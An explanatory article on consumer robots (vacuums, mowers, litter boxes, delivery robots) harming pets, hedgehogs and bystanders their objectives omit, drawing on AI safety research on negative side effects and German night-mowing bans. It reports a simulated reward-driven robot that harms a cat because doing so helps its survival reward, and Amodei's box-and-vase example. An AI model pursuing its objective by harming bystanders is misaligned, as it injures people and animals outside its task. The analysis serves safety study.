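# Pets, wildlife, children and passers-by that consumer robots were not designed around

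## What does it mean for a bystander to be missing from a robot's objective?

Consumer robots vacuum and mop floors, mow lawns, and carry meals and parcels along pavements, all with little supervision. Pets, wild animals, small children and passers-by use the same spaces. A bystander is a person or animal whom the robot affects but who is neither its user nor the target of its task. The robot's objective is whatever its designers built it to achieve, and it may be a learned reward, a planner's cost function or a written specification. A robot can harm a bystander while doing its job exactly as its designers intended. AI safety researchers call such a harm a negative side effect, meaning that the objective neither requires the harm nor counts it against the robot.

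Take a robot vacuum in a living room. Its central problem goes by the name of coverage path planning. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Path Planning*, surveyed 125 works on it and describe the common aim: cover the whole workspace while keeping path length, overlap, turns and energy use low. *C* (2025), which presents a planner for spaces the robot has not yet mapped, states the aim as complete coverage of the free space in minimum time. A designer might write the cost of a cleaning run as

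cost = a × (floor left uncovered) + b × (time taken) + c × (battery used)

where a, b and c set how much each item counts. The planner searches for the route with the lowest cost. Now put a sleeping cat on the rug. No term refers to it, and it affects the total only by forcing a detour.

A cat affects the robot's route only through the map, if at all. Vacuum makers seldom publish their code, but Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), an open-source software framework for mobile robots, shows a common design. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023) describe its cost map in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*. The map is a flat grid of squares, typically 5 centimetres a side, and each square holds a number from 0 to 255, where 254 means "occupied" and 255 means "unknown". A curled-up cat 40 centimetres long and 30 wide would mark 48 squares as occupied, and so would a rucksack of the same size. One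 of the planners then calculates the cost of each step as d × (1 + w × c/c_max), where d is the length of the step, c is the cost of the square, c_max is the maximum cost and w is a weight that the engineer picks. Squares near an obstacle have raised costs, which pushes the route away from it. At w = 2, for example, a step through a square at half the maximum cost counts double, whether the obstacle nearby is a cat or a table leg.

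A cat is worse off if the sensors miss it, because the map still marks its squares as "free". Those squares also count as floor the robot has yet to cover, so the cost function favours driving over them.

### State, action, reward and policy

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, whose parts are defined in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, how much charge it has and which squares are clean. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as turn left. After each action the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a number called a *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In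 reinforcement learning, the robot starts without full knowledge of how its surroundings respond and learns a policy by trial and error.

A cat can be missing from a robot's state, its reward, or both. If it is missing from the state, it is also missing from the reward. When a cat and a rucksack produce the same state, a reward function defined on states cannot penalize hitting one and not the other.

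A robot can detect a bystander and still harm it if its reward doesn't count that harm. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) shows this in a small simulation where a robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot observes the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, with the floor coded as 0, itself as 1 and the cat as −1, so the cat is part of the state. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every time step in which it stays operative. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right of the other does the harm. A harmed cat leaves the grid, and a harmed robot ends the episode. Robots trained on this reward alone harmed the cat more often than robots whose training gave the cat some weight. They also survived more easily, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. The paper calls the physics "somewhat-arbitrary", so the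 results can't be used to estimate real accident rates.

Few products learn in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results, found that most commercial wheeled robots still navigated with classical software, with separate modules for mapping, localization and planning, because learned policies fell short on safety, interpretability and generalization. Engineers add stop rules by hand. *Collision Monitor Node*, a manual page for the ROS 2 navigation package Nav2, describes a rule in which an engineer defines a zone around the robot and sets a threshold. The robot stops when that many sensor points fall inside the zone, and stays stopped until they are gone. Such a rule can protect a cat even if no engineer considered cats. The example settings in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* cut the speed to 30% when more than three points appear in an outer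 box, and stop the robot for obstacles in an inner box 40 centimetres deep and 60 wide.

For machines like these, the word "objective" must also cover the designer's specification, which is what the engineers decided the robot should do, what it should avoid, and what it could safely ignore. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the word almost as broadly, for both the reward function of a learning agent and the goal of a planner.

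### The task and everything else

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a task part, R_task, which covers what the robot is for, and an environment part, R_env, which covers how it should behave in its surroundings whatever the task. For a robot vacuum, R_task covers cleaning the floor. R_env would have to cover the cat, the fish tank's cable, a toddler's half-built tower and anything else in the home.

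The environment part, R_env, is harder to write. A designer builds the robot to solve a particular problem and so anticipates most of what bears on it, but R_env must cover everything beyond the task that could end badly. Lindner and colleagues relate this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, where a prediction about an action has to include both what will change and everything that should stay as it was. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes the resulting error as designers leaving out features that look irrelevant but turn out to be important.

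Leaving a feature out of a robot's objective affects how the robot behaves. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Knocking the vase over carries no penalty, so the robot does better by knocking it over if that helps the task even slightly. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but would then also have to list the wall sockets, the paintwork and any number of other things. In the vacuum's cost function above, the cat has a weight of zero, so any saving in time or battery outweighs harm to the cat.

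Teaching a robot by demonstration instead of programming it leaves a similar gap, because people cannot attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that infer a reward, a weighted sum of features of the scene, from human demonstrations. The demonstrations give clear evidence for some weights and leave others uncertain. In one example, a real robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen, and the features are the distance to the stove, the distance to a cat, and how directly the blade points at the cat. A teacher who concentrates on the stove gives the robot little evidence about how to weight the two cat features.

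In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot identifies the vague features and asks the person to choose between motions that differ in them. In simulation, after five such questions, this recovered the true reward 13.0% better than the standard way of choosing questions. However, the method relies on a list of candidate features supplied in advance, so the robot cannot ask about the cat if nobody put it on the list.

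Writing R_env means deciding whose interests count, as well as listing what could go wrong. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harms to parties outside a transaction: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." When an owner buys a robot vacuum from its maker, the cat is outside the transaction. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that the same effect can be good for one party and bad for another. A vacuum that drives the cat off the rug leaves the owner with a cleaner rug. Lindner and colleagues examine a shortcut, which is to penalize any change to the surroundings because people have already arranged them to suit themselves. This reasoning applies better to the homeowner than to a hedgehog on the lawn, since the hedgehog didn't arrange the lawn.

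### When the objective is at fault

Many harms to bystanders have causes other than the robot's objective. Lindner and colleagues give a strict test, which attributes a harm to the objective only if it would still occur under the best possible policy for the reward as written. Otherwise the harm has another cause, such as a learning process that tried something dangerous. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a wrong objective as one that does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

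In the grid simulation, the robot harms the cat because of its objective. An ideal player rewarded only for staying operative loses nothing by harming the cat and removes the only danger in the room. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a robot with a penalty of 100 for each harm to the cat, it harmed the cat less often, even with the standard learning algorithm.

The objective explains only some of the ways the living-room vacuum can hurt or frighten a cat. A planner that treats occupied squares as impassable will not send the robot across a cat that appears on the map. If the robot runs over the cat's tail because the tail lay too low for the sensors, the fault is in the sensing, since the best route on an accurate map would have gone around. But if the robot brushes past the sleeping cat on every run, the objective is the cause. Full coverage favours cleaning right up to the edge of each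 obstacle, and no term counts the cat's fright, so a better optimizer would brush past the cat more reliably.

The test needs care when engineers program a product by hand. Spending less on sensors is also a design decision, so one could define "specification" broadly enough that every harm counts as a fault of the objective. The test remains useful if one holds fixed what the robot should achieve and avoid, then asks what would happen if sensing, planning and hardware served that aim perfectly. The distinction matters in practice because rewriting the reward does little to protect a cat that the robot never detected.

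### Four places where a bystander can be missing

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. It separates the task (deliver the drink), the safety requirement (spill it on no one), the rule or cost function that implements the requirement, the evidence available to the robot, the action the robot selects, and what physically happens. Protection can fail at any of these stages. The implemented rule "may omit the dog", the observation may be out of date, or the arm may not move as predicted. For products already on sale, a broader classification is more practical. A bystander can be missing from the objective, from the sensors and recognition software, from the design of the body, or from the tests and operating rules.

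A bystander is missing from a robot's objective when no reward term, goal or line of the specification concerns them. Makers can add bystanders by hand, and some have begun to. Narwal, a vacuum manufacturer, advertises that its Flow 2 gives cables two inches of clearance and switches to a quiet mode near sleeping pets. Android Authority (2026) reported that the related Flow 2 Ultra can also find the owner's pets and has special modes for households with babies. Yanko Design's *Narwal Flow 2 at CES 2026* lists clearances of 8 millimetres for walls, 20 for pet bowls and 70 for pet waste. The company evidently considered animals, but the widest of these clearances is for pet waste, which would foul the machine.

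A quiet mode for sleeping pets works only if the robot can tell a pet from a cushion. Vacuum Wars explains that vacuums without AI recognition detect only that an obstacle exists. Their sensors are also limited, as Lanctot describes in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* for the review site RTINGS. A bump sensor, the oldest type, triggers only after the robot has hit something heavy enough to push in its front bumper. Low-resolution lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may pick up only large objects, and cameras need light. One of RTINGS's harder test obstacles is a sock lying flat on carpet, and a cat's tail on that carpet has a similar profile. Even with good cameras, the software can misjudge a scene. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers from camera images where a four-legged robot should not go. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation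 or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

The harm a robot's mistake can do depends on its weight and on which parts spin or can trap a paw or a finger. A vacuum's roller brush that pulls in a sock or a charging cable can also catch a tail, and a mower has blades instead of brushes. In a collision, mass and speed matter through kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second carries 0.18 joules. A 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries 45 joules, 250 times as much. Shielding a blade or lightening a chassis protects bystanders even when the robot's sensors miss them and its specification doesn't mention them.

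Tests and operating rules can omit the bystander even when the engineers have not. Lanctot defines obstacle avoidance as how well a vacuum avoids things that "could hinder the cleaning process". The RTINGS course consists of shoes, socks, a USB cord, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and two deposits of fake pet waste, with no animal or stand-in for one. Avoidance and human intervention rates make up 96% of the score, and a bonus for always avoiding the waste makes up the other 4%. A vacuum could earn full marks and still frighten or injure a cat, and a maker who designed only for the test would not find out.

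Operating rules set when the robot runs and who has to be present. According to Lanctot, running at night or while the owner is at work is arguably the whole point of a robot vacuum, and good obstacle avoidance makes this possible. Nobody is there at those times to move a cat out of the robot's way.

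## What do robot mowers do to hedgehogs and other small animals?

A robot mower works much like a robot vacuum, but the owner first has to mark out the lawn. For older models, the owner lays a wire around the edge that carries a signal the mower can detect. Many newer models use satellite positioning to follow a stored map, and some also have cameras. The mower drives around inside the boundary, returns to its dock to charge and goes out again on a schedule the owner sets. Its blades spin on a disc under a raised deck and cut only the tips of the grass.

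Cutting little and often produces denser turf than weekly mowing, with better resistance to pests and disease, according to the University of Florida's *Study finds robotic mowers improve Florida lawn health while reducing maintenance* (2026). It also gives an animal on the lawn more chances to meet the mower. If the chance of a meeting were 1% on each run, a number chosen only to show the arithmetic, the chance of at least one meeting in n runs would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Over a 26-week season, that is 23% with weekly mowing and 84% with nightly mowing.

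Robot mowers make little noise, and owners often run them at dusk and after dark to keep the lawn free during the day, according to Stadt Freiburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern in Freiburg* (2026), a German city's general order against night mowing. Hedgehogs, other small mammals and amphibians look for food at the same hours. Munich's environment department told councillors in Stadt München's *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz von Igeln* (2025) that owners seldom supervise a mower at night and that saving time is an important reason for buying one. Yet many manufacturers expressly advise against unattended use, according to Stadt Schwerin, a city in northern Germany that has its own night ban.

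### Why the mower misses an animal that stays still

Common models cannot detect a small animal until they touch it, according to Stadt Freiburg's order. In a typical design, the outer shell sits loosely on the chassis and triggers the bump sensor when pushed. A lift sensor stops the blades if the machine tips or rises. Unlike a vacuum on a bare floor, which can treat every touch as an obstacle, a mower constantly brushes against grass. Its designers therefore have to make it ignore light, low contacts, and a small animal may produce that kind of contact.

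A motionless animal can resist a mower's push with a force of at most μ × m × g before it starts to slide, where μ is the coefficient of friction between its body and the grass, m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A young hedgehog with a quarter of an adult's mass can resist with a quarter of the force. If the bumper takes more force than that to trigger, the mower pushes the animal along or rides over it. The lift sensor then helps only if the body is tall and firm enough to raise the machine. The mower in the Florida research cut at 2.4 inches (about 6 centimetres), so its blades could reach any part of an animal under the deck that was above that height.

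In product tests reported in 2022 and 2024, the German consumer testing organization Stiftung Warentest found that robot mowers drove over anything too small for them to detect, according to the City of Munich. The mowers did not stop even when a beechwood rod several centimetres thick went under them, and some reacted late or not at all to a dummy of a crawling child's foot.

A hedgehog in danger curls up and relies on its spines instead of fleeing, so it stays in the mower's path. Frogs, toads and newts are usually too slow to escape, according to the city of Freiburg, whose order also covers them. Another city's night ban, Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern*, protects small vertebrates in general.

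German authorities in Freiburg, Munich and Schwerin treat it as settled that hedgehogs curl up when a mower approaches, but none of their documents cites an experiment with live hedgehogs. Although the general reflex is well known, a policy that depends on it would benefit from more detail. How often encounters end in injury depends on how many hedgehogs walk away when they hear a mower, how close it comes before the others curl up, and whether hedgehogs learn from a first encounter.

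### Tests with dead hedgehogs and dummies

Researchers in Denmark tested 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs and dummies in 2021. None detected a hedgehog before touching it, and young animals were a particular problem. This summary comes from *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion to protect hedgehogs from mowers that Green members put before Germany's parliament, the Bundestag.

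The finding concerns whether mowers detect hedgehogs without touching them. A mower that bumps into a hedgehog, backs off and leaves it unhurt still counts as a failure, and the finding doesn't show how many bodies the blades cut. Using dead hedgehogs could also skew the result in either direction, because they can't walk away or tense into a ball that might trigger a bumper or lift the deck. The test compares machines well, but it doesn't measure how often mowers and hedgehogs meet in gardens.

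Newer mowers are better at avoiding hedgehogs. Five models in a German test in 2025 still failed to do so reliably, but Ebner and colleagues report substantial progress in the latest tests, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. They give no figures, but they had little reason to exaggerate the progress, since it weakens their case for a night ban. Stadt Freiburg wrote two months later that shops did not yet offer enough models that could recognize an animal and stop or steer around it.

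### Injured hedgehogs in rescue stations

The Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin registered 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, of which 47% (about 174) died. Ebner and colleagues present these figures as part of the case against mowers. Stadt Schwerin, apparently describing the same research, more cautiously attributes the cuts to electrically powered garden tools. String trimmers can also cut hedgehogs, so mowers may not have caused all 370 cases.

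The number of injured hedgehogs in the country could be higher than the number of recorded cases, because an injured hedgehog is recorded only if someone finds it. Hurt animals crawl into hedges, and scavengers eat many of the dead. These missed cases also make the death rate uncertain. It would be too low if the worst-injured animals die in hiding, and too high if those with shallow cuts recover unnoticed.

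A hedgehog station in Schwandorf, a rural district in Bavaria, had taken in 200 injured hedgehogs by 4 September 2025 and attributed 70 of the cases (35%) to mowers. In 2024 it took in about 90 with such injuries, but the 2025 count stops in early September, so the figures don't show a decline. The district published these counts in its January 2026 ban on operating mowers at night, the *Allgemeinverfügung der Unteren Naturschutzbehörde des Landkreises Schwandorf zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme*. Ebner and colleagues cite about 400 injured and up to 40 dead hedgehogs in Leipzig in 2024, but don't separate mower injuries from the rest.

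Karlsruhe, by contrast, had received no reports of hedgehogs injured or killed by mowers, according to Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026). This is weak evidence of safety, because people who find an injured hedgehog are more likely to take it to a rescue station than to notify the city, and owners have little reason to report their own machines.

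These records are not enough to calculate how many hedgehogs mowers kill each year, or how far mowers contribute to the species' decline. The decline itself is better supported. Stadt Schwerin notes that the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed the western European hedgehog as near threatened for the first time in 2024. The main suspected causes are a shortage of insects to eat and the loss of hedges and rough ground. According to Stadt München, road traffic is the most likely cause of violent death for hedgehogs in built-up areas. Mowers add a danger in the gardens to which hedgehogs have retreated, and that danger may be growing. Ebner and colleagues cite sales of 110,000 mowers between January and April 2025, 45% more than in the same months of 2024.

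### Night bans

The simplest remedy is to mow by day. In October 2024, Cologne became the first large German city to require this, and many others have followed. ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported in August on towns and districts in the state of Hesse that were adopting bans on night mowing. Freiburg's order, which is typical, forbids mowing from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise and exempts green roofs. Schwandorf instead sets fixed hours for each month, which allow 15 hours of mowing a day in June and seven and a half in November. Most owners lose little, since a lawn doesn't need to be cut at any particular hour.

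The missing data have led authorities to opposite conclusions. Germany's nature conservation law forbids injuring or killing individual animals of specially protected species, including hedgehogs and all native amphibians, whatever the effect on the population. Stadt Freiburg argued that the authorities could never enforce this case by case, because victims hide or disappear, so a general ban was necessary. Stadt München argued in May 2025 that the law required a concrete danger, and that nobody could demonstrate one without knowing how many hedgehogs were affected. Munich's officials therefore advised against a city ban, though they wanted the federal government to introduce one. They also pointed out that the city's noise rules already kept mowers off private lawns between 8 pm and 8 am. Ebner and colleagues list Munich among the cities with a ban a year later, so either the city had since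 adopted one or they counted the noise rules as a ban.

Germany's federal noise rules, written before robot mowers were common, restrict the hours when commercial lawnmowers can run. But Bavaria's environment ministry defines a lawnmower as a machine that a person guides or drives, so the city of Munich reads the limits as not applying to robot mowers.

Nobody has yet published a measurement of how a night ban affects injuries. Cologne told Karlsruhe that it had no reported breaches, which could mean that owners comply or that no one checks. The city of Munich considered it impossible to check private gardens effectively with its staff. A better measure than reported breaches would be the number of cut hedgehogs arriving at rescue stations before and after a ban, compared with areas that have none. Schwandorf already has the pre-ban figures for one station.

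Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reported that the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban in November 2026, favouring public information and wildlife-friendly gardens instead. The cantonal parliament had yet to decide. Landkreis Schwandorf considered information alone inadequate, because injured hedgehogs were still being brought in despite Bavaria's existing campaigns. There might have been more injuries without those campaigns, but a substantial problem remained.

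### Changes to the machine

Owners can easily ignore or forget a ban that depends on their own schedules, so Ebner and colleagues propose building it into the software. From 2027, new mowers would not run between one hour before sunset and one hour after sunrise, whatever the owner's settings, except on sports clubs' pitches. Manufacturers would also have to update suitable mowers already in use, free of charge, by March 2027. Many mowers can already measure brightness with a camera or get sunset times through an app, and some manufacturers have introduced hedgehog-friendly default settings.

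A night-time lockout would still leave some animals exposed. Hedgehogs are sometimes active by day, and others rest at the edge of the lawn, where a mower working close to a hedge can reach them. *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter*, a February 2026 article in the legal magazine PUBLICUS, argues that robot mowing already breaks German law at any hour, because the way the machines work inherently endangers small animals. That is a minority position among the authorities, whose bans all allow mowing during the day.

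Protection by day therefore depends on the machine's body and sensors. Designers can set the blades further in from the edge of the deck, which gives the mower more time to react after a bump. At half a metre per second, a gap of 15 centimetres allows 0.3 seconds to stop or turn. Hinged blades, which fold back when they hit something solid, may make cuts shallower. Neither change gives much protection to an animal that slides under the deck without triggering a sensor. The German authorities cite no measurements of how many injuries either would prevent.

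Animal detection has more potential, if buyers can tell which mowers have it. A council motion in Stadt Karlsruhe (2025) asked whether a night ban could exempt mowers shown not to harm vertebrates, and conceded that no standard for this existed. The Leibniz Institute and technical experts from the computer magazine *c't* are developing a hedgehog dummy for such a test. The dummy will need to represent young animals as well as adults, because a mower that stops for an adult hedgehog may still run over a small one.

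### Where the hedgehog is missing

Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, mention hedgehogs and mowers as an example of encounters that are often "unplanned and secondary to the robot's intended task". Hedgehogs were not considered in any of the four places set out earlier. The mower's only aim is to keep grass short, its touch sensors miss hedgehogs, its blades can kill them, and until recently neither product tests nor operating hours took them into account.

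The most direct cause of most of these injuries is that the mower's sensors miss the hedgehog, just as the vacuum's sensors missed the cat's tail that lay too low. The mower's objective is usually not the cause, because a machine designed to avoid obstacles would have gone around the hedgehog if it had detected it. Operating hours are the next most direct cause, because they determine how often the sensors have to detect a hedgehog. A ban on mowing at night protects hedgehogs even from the oldest and cheapest machines.

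Which animals a mower is designed to avoid matters more for smaller species. If its designers considered only hedgehogs, pets and people, a mower with perfect sensors could still run over a newt. Stadt Dortmund's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern*, which bans running robot mowers at night, extends protection to invertebrates. A mower that stopped for every beetle would cut very little grass, so for the smallest animals, limiting when it runs is more practical than requiring it to avoid them.

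## What goes wrong between household robots and pets?

A pet can meet the household vacuum every day, far more often than a hedgehog is likely to meet a mower. In the best-known case, the harm came from what the pet had left on the floor. Jesse Newton, a dog owner, described it in a Facebook post that Frake (2016) reprinted in *Getting a Robot Vacuum for the Holidays?*

Newton's vacuum was a Roomba, made by the American company iRobot, and it ran at 1:30 every morning. One night after midnight, his puppy defecated on the living-room rug, and the robot later drove through the mess. Faeces stuck to the chequered tread on its wheels and came off on floorboards, rugs, furniture legs and toy boxes, leaving trails 25 feet (7.6 metres) long. At 3 am Newton's four-year-old son came to his parents' bed with faeces on his feet. Newton cleaned until 6 am and gave up on the rug.

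The robot had followed its normal routine. In the vacuum cost function given earlier, a patch of floor stops adding to the cost once the robot has driven over it, even if the robot leaves it dirtier. After the robot hit the faeces, each new patch it drove over lowered the cost but made the house dirtier, so a vacuum that missed half the floor would have done less damage.

Whether the robot's objective was at fault depends on how that objective is stated. If it was to cover the floor, the objective was at fault, because a robot that met it perfectly would have spread the faeces just as thoroughly. If it was to clean the floor, the fault was in the sensors, which could not distinguish faeces from carpet or detect that the robot was leaving dirt behind.

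Roombas can run over pet feces and smear it around the home. A spokesman for the manufacturer told the Guardian, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot", according to Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes*. One owner said it had happened to her five to ten times in two years. Once, the robot zigzagged over the mess and left a large asterisk-shaped smear on the floor. She thought it was trying to clean the spot, and if so, its response to dirt made the smearing worse.

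iRobot had no technical solution in 2016. Its advice was to avoid scheduled runs in homes where a dog might leave such a mess. That would have prevented Newton's case, but it also gives up much of the convenience of owning the machine.

### Recognizing pet waste

iRobot first tried sensors for pressure and odour, according to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*, and turned to image recognition when they didn't work. A pressure sensor would presumably have reacted only after the robot had touched the mess, and a smell is hard to trace to an exact spot on the floor. To train the new software, employees photographed their own pets' waste from different angles. The company also made models out of Play-Doh, "many, many thousands" of them by its chief executive's estimate, as Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reported. The resulting vacuum, the Roomba j7+,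 went on sale in 2021 for $849.

iRobot backed it with a "Pet Owner Official Promise". If the robot failed to avoid solid cat or dog waste within a year of purchase, the company would replace it, according to iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*. The European terms from iRobot excluded vomit, hairballs and non-solid waste, which are the messes a sick animal is most likely to leave. They also ruled out any payment for damaged carpets and floors, or for cleaning them.

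Under these terms, Newton would have received a new robot but nothing for the rug or the night's work. He got a new robot anyway, because the shop that sold him the Roomba had a lifetime warranty. The promise gave iRobot a financial reason to get better at recognizing solid waste, since it might have to replace a robot after each failure, but no comparable reason to avoid frightening or hurting the dog.

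### How well current vacuums avoid it

Object recognition can work well. The product-testing site Reviewed tested the j7+ and a Samsung rival on a conference table among piles of fake pet waste. The j7+ touched none of them in several runs from different starting points, while the Samsung nudged one and backed away. The testers chose a bare table to isolate object recognition, but it is an easier setting than a living room.

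The obstacle course at RTINGS, described earlier, is closer to a real home. Lanctot explains that any contact with the fake waste counts as a failure, and the score comes from the worst of three runs. This rule is strict, but three runs can easily miss an occasional failure. A vacuum that touched waste in one run out of five would still avoid it in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The tester also removes the waste as soon as the robot touches it, so the test measures whether a vacuum makes contact but not how far it would spread the mess.

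Results in 2026 vary widely between models. RTINGS's *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* found that the Dyson consistently avoided pet waste, while its *Ecovacs DEEBOT X9 PRO OMNI Robot Vacuum Review* found that the Ecovacs did not. In November, RTINGS added a note to the Ecovacs review recommending Ecovacs's newer X12 OmniCyclone to anyone who needs reliable avoidance. Vacuum Wars reported that another Ecovacs model, the T90 Pro Omni, avoided 23 of the 24 objects on its test course.

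The technology site CNET obtained much worse results from a group of 24 models. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* describes the course, which has six obstacles: three piles of simulated pet waste, a lamp cord, a pet toy and a sock. Seven models avoided none of them. One of the seven was the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance". The SwitchBot S20 avoided five obstacles but got a pile of fake waste wrapped around its wheel. A count of obstacles avoided doesn't reflect how serious each failure is, and hitting faeces once can matter more to an owner than five clean passes around socks and cables.

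Techwalla concludes that the vacuums that clean best tend to be the worst at avoiding obstacles. It quotes the explanation that strong cleaning requires speed and close contact with the floor, which leave less time to recognize an object and react. This is plausible, but the published figures support it only weakly. The best cleaner in the group, the Mova V50 Ultra Complete, picked up 65% of debris on average and avoided three of the six obstacles. Seven models avoided none, including the Eureka J15 Pro Ultra, which had the worst cleaning score.

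Avoiding obstacles conflicts more clearly with cleaning the floor right next to them. One of CNET's piles sits in a corner, and a robot that keeps clear of it has to leave the corner dirty. RTINGS's reviewers likewise marked the Dyson down for skipping floor near obstacles. Designers have to decide how much floor to leave uncleaned to lower the chance of contact, and a setting with "pet" in its name may not favour caution. The Noesis Florio has a pet mode that improves hair removal, but according to its app, the mode may make the robot worse at avoiding obstacles.

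### Injuries from brushes and wheels

None of these courses includes a live animal. The roller is a danger to tails, some newer rollers also contain rotating blades that cut tangled hair, and the drive wheels could pinch a paw.

How often robot vacuums injure pets is unclear. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers for *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* and found that only nine had studied encounters with animals directly. Those nine covered drones, delivery robots and mowers, among other machines. The review's categories did not include household vacuums, so it doesn't show how often they injure pets. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal and isn't backed by an injury register.

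Anecdotes are a poor guide to how often things go wrong because people share the most entertaining ones. Newton's post drew more than 140,000 reactions and 200,000 shares, according to NBC New York. An owner whose cat lost some fur to a roller would be unlikely to post about it or to reach that many people.

Vets could supply better figures. An owner whose pet has a crushed paw has good reason to take it to a vet and will often know the cause. If vets recorded those causes and researchers estimated how many homes have both a pet and a robot, the researchers could calculate an injury rate. The figures would still miss minor injuries and animals that were only frightened.

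### Litter boxes, where the cat is the user

An automatic litter box removes used litter after the cat has left, typically by turning a drum or closing off a compartment. Because the cat is the user rather than a bystander, a designer can't overlook it as a mower's designer can overlook a hedgehog. The machine needs some way to detect a cat just to time its cleaning.

Sensors in a robotic litter box don't guarantee a cat's safety. In The Daily Dot's *'There is a reason the Litter Robot is 1K'*, an owner named Carli Jay reported finding her cat Mochi dead in the morning, hanging from a new litter box whose door had closed on Mochi's neck. The box had sensors and an app that told Jay when Mochi used it. Jay said it had often stopped when Mochi stood in front of it, but "something happened" in the night.

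This is one owner's account of one death. Jay did not name the brand, and the article gives no results from any examination of the machine. The sensor may have failed, the software may have failed to respond to its signal, or the cat may have put her head somewhere the sensor didn't cover. Several commenters blamed cheap imitations of better-known boxes, but they were speculating about a product they couldn't identify.

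The account does show why detection alone may not be enough. A door that stops with a cat's neck in the gap can keep strangling the cat. To free the cat, the door must either reverse or be weak enough for the cat to push open. A weak door also protects a cat that the sensors miss.

### A dog and a curved path

A robot can also distress a pet without touching it. In a Finnish-led survey covering 212 dogs that had encountered delivery robots, about 17% reacted badly the first time, for instance by barking intensely or backing away. Some owners later avoided narrow pavements where the robots often appeared. The researchers suspected that the robots' straight paths and sudden changes in movement were partly responsible, but their only evidence was the owners' reports.

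In *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare*, Zhang and Smith (2026) tried out a robot that curves away from dogs, which might stress them less than one that drives straight past. Dogs tend to approach each other in a curve when they want to avoid conflict, and a direct frontal approach can seem threatening to them.

The researchers tested this on one dog, an 11-month-old shepherd mix who already froze, barked or retreated when she met delivery robots. The trials took place at her home with a wheeled robot 25 centimetres long that moved at 30 centimetres per second. She began each trial on a training mat and could retreat to her bed at any time. The researchers first measured her alert distance, the distance at which she visibly reacted to the robot, and set it at 60 centimetres.

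The robot's control software could not steer it through a smooth curve, so the researchers approximated one with short straight segments. The length of each segment was

ℓ = 2 × AD × sin(45° / (N − 1))

where AD is the alert distance and N is the number of stops at which the robot turned. With AD = 60 centimetres and N = 4, this gives three segments of about 31 centimetres. The robot turned 75° away from the dog, then back by 30°, 30° and 15°, which left it facing in its original direction on a line 60 centimetres further to the side. It stopped for every turn.

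Straight and curved passes alternated, and a coin flip decided which came first. After each pass, the observer timed how long the dog took to accept a treat once the robot was out of her sight.

| Trial | Path | The dog's behaviour | Time to accept a treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Watched and froze (1 s each), retreated (3 s), then approached the robot from behind | 30 s |
| 2 | Curved | Watched (2 s), froze (3 s), fled (5 s) | 37 s |
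| 3 | Straight | Watched (5 s) | 12 s |
| 4 | Curved | Watched (4 s), froze (2 s), retreated (2 s) | 22 s |
| 5 | Straight | Watched (1 s) | Immediate |
| 6 | Curved | Watched (under 1 s) | Immediate |

The curved path produced the stronger reactions, contrary to the hypothesis. Growing used to the robot can't explain this, because each curved pass came after a straight one, so familiarity should have weakened her reactions to the curved path. By the last two trials she hardly reacted to either path, which ended the comparison.

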